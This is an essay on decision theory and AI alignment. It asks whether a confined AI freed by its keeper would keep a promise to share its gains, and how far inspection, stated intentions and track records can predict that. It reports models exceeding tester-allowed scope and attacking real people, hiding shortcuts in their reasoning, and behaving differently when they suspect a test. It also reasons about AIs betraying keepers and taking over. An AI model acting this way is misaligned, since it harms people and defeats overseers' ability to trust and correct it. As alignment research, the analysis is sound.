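FDT and UDT both tell an agent who can see a full box to leave the $1,000 behind, but they may not give the same advice to an agent who calculates the predictor's guess. A UDT agent sets aside only what it has observed. With enough computing power, the reasoning it uses to choose a policy can include a complete calculation of the guess, and UDT as usually formulated has no rule for setting aside the result. FDT lets the prediction vary only if it depends on the agent's decision, and Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately left open how an agent discovers such dependence. An agent that simulates the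 predictor's brain cell by cell can derive her guess without mentioning its own decision, and may conclude that the guess does not depend on that decision.

A keeper faces the same difficulty. Suppose she releases an AI because she has correctly worked out that it would pay her. The freed AI then simulates her and finds that, given her brain and what she saw, she was bound to release it. If it treats this as fixed, it pays her nothing. But then her reasoning was wrong, and a better reasoner would have foreseen the simulation and not released the AI.

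*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) sets a stricter condition for deferring to a predictor who has all the agent's data and possibly more. If the agent doesn't believe that the predictor knows more than it does about how the agent decides, taking both boxes is the only optimal choice. An AI that can read its own code will seldom believe this about a person. FDT doesn't require the predictor to know more, since two calculators can depend on the same sum even if neither has more information than the other.

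### Proofs, trust and deciding early

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. In both, the agent searches for a proof that one of its acts leads to the best possible payoff, then the next best, and so on, and performs the first act for which it finds a proof. The predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills the box only if she proves that the agent will take one box.

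In the version that turns out well, the predictor uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and the agent uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which let it prove that everything provable from the arithmetic axioms is true. The agent can therefore prove that the box is full if and only if it takes one box, so it takes one box and gets the million.

In the version that turns out badly, the predictor and the agent swap axioms. Only the predictor's search is now limited. The agent can retrace everything she does, but its axioms are too weak to show that her axioms are sound. It takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. In the later discussion, one participant noted that the agent may be right to take both boxes if it can't tell whether the predictor's reasoning is consistent.

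These results suggest that it is possible to retrace someone's reasoning without having grounds to trust it. An AI might be able to retrace every step by which a keeper decided to release it and still have nothing like a proof that her hunches about AIs are correct.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski 2017) proposes that an agent should choose its policy before it has thought long enough to calculate the prediction. The agent thinks briefly, chooses a policy for using the results of further thought, and then thinks for longer. A predictor who can follow the first stage will respond to the policy chosen there, so the agent does best to choose a policy of taking one box. It sticks to this policy even after it has calculated her guess.

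One of Demski's examples resembles the case of a keeper. A creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent finds planting flowers a nuisance but prefers it to never existing. Under his proposal, the agent plants them if it chooses its policy before working out that it exists. If it starts from the fact that it exists, the proposal gives it no such reason to plant them. An AI that started from the fact that it had already been freed would likewise have no reason to pay.

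Demski also noticed that an agent need be no more reliable than a predictor demands. If she fills the box whenever she is at least 95% sure that the agent will take only that box, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time. Soares's keeper was willing to release an AI that had a 50% chance of giving her half the universe. Even if she could follow the AI's early reasoning perfectly, its best policy would be to keep the deal only slightly more than 50% of the time, giving her about a quarter of the universe on average. An AI with a more demanding keeper would keep the deal more often.

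Demski called his proposal "a dirty trick" because it depends on stopping the first stage at the right moment. The agent's beliefs are too poor to support a sensible policy if it chooses too early, and it already knows the predictor's guess if it chooses too late. In a later discussion of the post, Martín Soto argued that no general rule can find the right moment, because an agent can know which facts to avoid learning only if it has already thought about them or was lucky in its starting beliefs. Demski thought human intuitions might be some guide, and warned that an agent that sets too much aside could hand control to beings that people don't think exist.

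Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, suggested another way to stop an agent from learning the guess too soon. His predictor expects the agent to take one box only if she can prove that it will. The agent adopts a rule to take both boxes if it discovers, within a certain number of steps, that she predicted one box. Taking both boxes would make her proof wrong, so if her proofs are sound, the agent can't discover the prediction in that many steps. It then has to decide without knowing her guess, which might make the agent simple enough for her to predict.

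Dai asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat this way, and Nesov replied that he had not proposed a complete decision procedure. One of the open problems he listed was proving that both sides end up choosing one box. The method also needs a predictor who is never wrong when she expects cooperation. A keeper who relies on a hunch can be wrong, so the AI could learn that she trusted it and then cheat her without any contradiction.

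### When being simulated helps the weaker side

Being easy to simulate can also help a person. Soares and Fallenstein described a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the agent can simulate them fully, so they write 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1.

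The human only needs to know that the agent will find out her number and choose its best response to it. She doesn't need to predict the agent in detail. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a smaller version in which a player can safely ask for $1 or try for $2. Trying for $2 is better if the other side predicts her correctly more than half the time. One commenter compared the weaker player to a rock on a car's accelerator in a game of chicken. The rock wins because it can't swerve.

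This advantage doesn't carry over to a promise that the AI must keep after its release. In both cases the AI treats the human's choice as fixed and does what is best for itself. In Slepnev's game that means accepting $1, because the agent gets nothing unless its number fits with the human's. A freed AI needs nothing more from its keeper, so it does best by paying nothing.

Changing the AI so that it no longer does this could therefore hurt people as well as help them. If it settled its policy before calculating her number, it might keep its deals with her, but it might also decide to write 9 whatever she wrote and leave her to settle for 1. A commenter on the smaller version suggested that the agent would gain by rewriting itself in this way.

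Some people doubt that agent simulates predictor is a fair test of a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares defend Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor responds only to what an agent decides. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* objects that this defense fails when the predictor can predict only agents with simple enough algorithms, since two agents that make the same decision can then get different results. This may excuse FDT and UDT for doing badly, but it doesn't help a keeper, who has to deal with whatever AI she has.

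She might do better to make the deal while the AI is still too weak to simulate her. It would then have to choose its policy without knowing her guess, as Demski's method requires, and she might be able to follow more of its reasoning. But it would be able to simulate her long before it had finished its side of the deal, and it would keep the deal only if it still followed the policy it chose when it was weaker.

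## How well people can predict what an AI will do

Soares's keeper couldn't tell whether the AI would keep its side of the deal, but later keepers may be better informed. *Logical Decision Theories* (Noosphere89, 2022) gave two reasons to expect this. First, AI would probably advance slowly enough for people to keep understanding it. Noosphere89 gave only a 2–3% chance that the first human-level AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human understanding, and thought that confined AIs would find it much harder to escape than Soares's institute believed. Second, research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to make a model report what it knows even when its training gives it no reason to. If this research succeeded, even for a limited set of questions, an AI could no longer fool people into a deal, and their decision to release it would depend on what it was going to do.

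This reply works only if the AI has already decided what it will do, since no tool can read a decision that the AI has not yet made. People would also have to act on what they learned and, even if they were desperate, refuse to deal with an AI that was going to cheat them.

Noosphere89 also doubted that any single AI would stay in control of the world for long. If other powers could still punish the AI, it would have ordinary reasons to keep its word, whether or not the keeper had predicted it. Noosphere89 then turned to trade across an infinite universe, and reasoned that because it would contain infinitely many human civilizations and infinitely many unaligned AIs, the two sides should split everything equally. A commenter objected that comparing two infinities gives no definite answer, and that a better way of weighing the two sides might give them unequal bargaining power.

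*Max Harms's Shortform* describes a plan in which people build AI slowly enough that they still have a 30% chance of stopping the first one that could take over. They offer to release it if it takes only half the stars and helps them get the rest. An AI that valued each additional star equally would refuse, since it would prefer a 70% chance of everything to a near-certain half. The plan therefore calls for an AI that prefers the near-certain half. But even that AI would do better by accepting the offer and then taking everything, so people would still need to predict whether it would keep the deal.

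### Predicting how a model responds to a change

Under FDT, inspection gives an AI a reason to keep its promise if the chance d of exposing a planned betrayal exceeds the promised share s. If inspection can raise false alarms, d must exceed s by a larger margin. Nobody has measured d for a deal like this one, but researchers have measured a related ability, which is how well a predictor can work out what a model would have done in slightly different circumstances.

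In 26 of 30 attempts, the language model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short computer function could return. The function had two parameters named "max" and "min". When Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. In *Would this change your answer?*, they collected thousands of explanations of this kind by having one AI look for unexpected behavior in another, edit the prompt and measure how often the behavior still occurred.

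The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. In some trials, Opus could also use one of three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The tools also didn't help when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, or when another AI spent a night searching for better ways to use them.

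These results make inspection a weaker basis for predicting what an AI will do. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but they almost never showed that the feature caused the behavior. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. A keeper needs to know about the same kind of link: whether being free would cause this AI to keep everything.

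The same kinds of tools have done better at finding behavior that researchers deliberately trained into a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary language. AI agents equipped with it were better than others at working out what was wrong with an intentionally misaligned model, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a trained-in quirk stands out because it fills the activations with concepts unrelated to the prompt. Behavior that arises naturally is harder to spot because its cause is usually something in the prompt.

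If a treacherous AI thinks about betraying its operator while doing her accounts, the thought might stand out in its activations. But if it has no plan and will simply betray her once it is free to, its activations may look normal until then.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026) tried to predict a model's behavior without explaining it. They trained a copy of the model to read one of the model's written chains of reasoning and forecast two things: how often the model would give the same answer again, and how removing part of the question would affect the answer. They determined the correct forecasts by running the model ten times on each question and ten times on each altered version.

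The trained forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reading the same reasoning, and used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This strengthens the case for inspection, because it shows that a model's reasoning contains information about its future behavior that even a capable reader misses. But the models were small, with about two and seven billion parameters, and the questions were about mathematics, logic and facts from Wikipedia. A forecaster trained on two of these subjects needed some further training on the third, and nobody can train one on examples of the same AI taking over the world and then deciding whether to keep its side of the deal.

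The predictors in both studies were AI systems. A keeper could use one as an adviser, and if its advice depended on what the confined AI was going to do, her decision would too. But she would have to trust the adviser, which might have its own reasons for wanting the other AI released or kept confined.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people might hope to find a planned betrayal there. Google warned about relying on this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, it accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts affect the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write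 in their reasoning.

This result means inspection is less reliable when developers have trained a model to produce reasoning that looks acceptable. They might do this by accident, as Google did, or gradually, by retraining or discarding every model whose reasoning mentions cheating and keeping the rest. A keeper would then learn little from finding no sign of a planned betrayal, because a treacherous AI that had come through this process wouldn't show one either.

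Written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, people will have to rely more on reading activations.

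Anthropic's interpretability team once concentrated on explaining neural networks completely, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, according to Lindsey et al. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. So the researchers best placed to explain an AI completely don't expect to do so soon, and a keeper who needed something like FairBot's proof couldn't get it from them. But a small promise requires only a small d. Anthropic already uses monitors based on turning activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. Such tools might give an AI a reason to keep a promise of a few percent of its gains, if people knew how often the tools worked on an AI that was trying to evade them.

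### What models say about themselves

A person could also ask the AI what it will do, but an honest answer helps only if the AI can predict its own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would have changed their own behavior. Both improved considerably, including on prompts from a source they had not seen in training. Their predictions were then about as good as those of Opus 4.8, which used the transcript alone.

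The researchers then tested whether the models used knowledge of themselves that an outsider would lack. They trained two models of similar size to predict both themselves and each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether models have such knowledge, and this one found no evidence of it.

This result makes an AI's stated intention to keep a deal weaker evidence that it will, and makes inspection by outsiders slightly stronger evidence. If a model knows itself only as well as a well-informed outsider does, its sincere promise is no more reliable than the outsider's forecast. When the researchers instead trained models to explain their behavior in their own words, the explanations helped weaker AI systems predict the models' behavior but misled stronger ones by confidently describing effects that often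 didn't occur.

Success on one type of question may not carry over to others either. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on questions where researchers had planted a hint in the prompt, but by only 2 points on a more general set. A deal for half the universe differs from any test much more than those two sets of questions differ from each other.

An incident in July 2026 showed that a model's judgments can also differ from its conduct. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the testers had allowed in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

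*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often attacked people even when it would say, if the researchers asked it directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were part of the test. Models from other developers behaved similarly. AISI (2026) reported that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

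This is the clearest evidence against relying on stated intentions. The researchers asked the model about harm rather than a promise, and its answers may have been sincere. But they poorly predicted what it did when it had a task to finish. An AI deciding whether to hand over half the universe would also have a competing goal.

### Track records and tests

The same incident shows how easily a short record can mislead. If Mythos 5 oversteps in nine of 43 runs on average, and the runs are independent, it has about a 31% chance of behaving well in five runs in a row. Someone who watched only those five would think it was safe. Past conduct would therefore be an unreliable guide even to what the AI would do under the same conditions next week.

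Models also increasingly recognize tests. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in the re-created incident, but said more often that they were being tested. They may have improved, or they may have been better at noticing when to behave. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested and didn't say so. Past conduct is therefore a weaker basis for predicting what an AI will do. People who stage a fake release to test an AI could check its activations and ignore any trial in which it suspected a test. If the check worked, the staged release would be more useful, because it wouldn't depend on fooling the AI every time.

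Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence to argue that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. One is that earlier Anthropic models didn't seem to have any. This argument predicts how a model will behave from how similar models behaved, so an AI that was going to break a deal would benefit from its predecessors' good reputation just as an honest one would. The report also relies on what is known about the models' training and on an assessment of the models themselves.

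Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

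METR's main reason for reassurance, that an AI is too weak to do harm, doesn't apply to an AI that could take over the universe after its release. Its keeper would have to rely on the kind of evidence that METR found inadequate.

### From a model to its successor

In all these studies, researchers could find out how a model would respond to a different prompt by changing the prompt and running the model again. A keeper won't be able to do this. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their predictors are of no practical use, since anyone with access to the model could try the edited prompt. They offer the test as a stand-in for cases where nobody can check the answer. A takeover is such a case, because people can't go back and see what the AI does a second time.

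A present model is also much easier to predict than the far more capable system it may become. An AI that makes a promise while confined might redesign itself many times before it has to keep the promise. Its successor may notice options the original never considered, or interpret the promise differently. People may not see such changes coming, because a model's capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger, a possibility that Anthropic's report lists among its limitations.

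Suppose inspectors spot a plan to cheat 90% of the time when the AI already has one, and never raise a false alarm. If only three in ten betrayals would begin as a plan the AI had before its release, the inspectors would expose 27% of coming betrayals, so d would be 27%. That is enough to make the AI keep a promise to hand over a quarter of its gains, but not half. If only one in ten betrayals began that way, d would be 9%, and the AI would keep a promise to hand over at most 9%. Better tools for examining the AI before its release couldn't raise d above 30% in the first case or 10% in the second, because the remaining betrayals would come from decisions the AI had not yet made when it was inspected.

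Slow progress would help, as Noosphere89 hoped. If each generation of AI were only slightly more capable than the last, people could forecast how the next one would behave, then build it and check the forecast. After several rounds they would know how well their forecasts carried over from one generation to the next. They still couldn't check a forecast about the first AI that could take everything, but they would have better evidence than they have now.

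In the discussion of Noosphere89's reply, jacob_cannell suggested studying AIs inside a simulated world whose inhabitants know nothing about computers and can't invent them. Like Kaarel's simulated societies, these AIs would have no reason to suspect a test. But because the aim was to evaluate a design rather than an individual AI trained on it, the results would be evidence about AIs of that design in general. Under FDT, they would give a particular AI a reason to keep a deal only if it still ran the same decision function as the simulated AIs.

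### Whether language models reason like FDT agents

Predicting an AI's choice would be easier if people knew which decision theory it followed. *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) tests language models with two types of question. Some have answers that every decision theorist would accept, and test whether a model understands the problem. Others are about cases where the theories disagree, and test which theory the model favors.

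The tested models' attitudes varied considerably, so knowing that an AI is a language model doesn't help much in predicting which theory it favors. But each model's attitudes were fairly consistent across different questions, and the models that understood the problems best tended to favor EDT over CDT. These models are now well behind the best ones, so the finding is mainly of historical interest, but it raises a problem for anyone who hopes that more capable AIs will keep their deals.

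EDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem, as FDT agents do, but they don't pay the driver once they are in the city. A freed AI that followed EDT would keep everything, however well its keeper had predicted it. So a model that says it would take one box might still break its promise. To find out whether it reasons like an FDT agent, people would have to ask it about cases where the agent already has what it wanted, such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

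Even the right answers to those questions would be only stated intentions. An AI following CDT would have a reason to give the same answers if it thought people would release only AIs that gave them.
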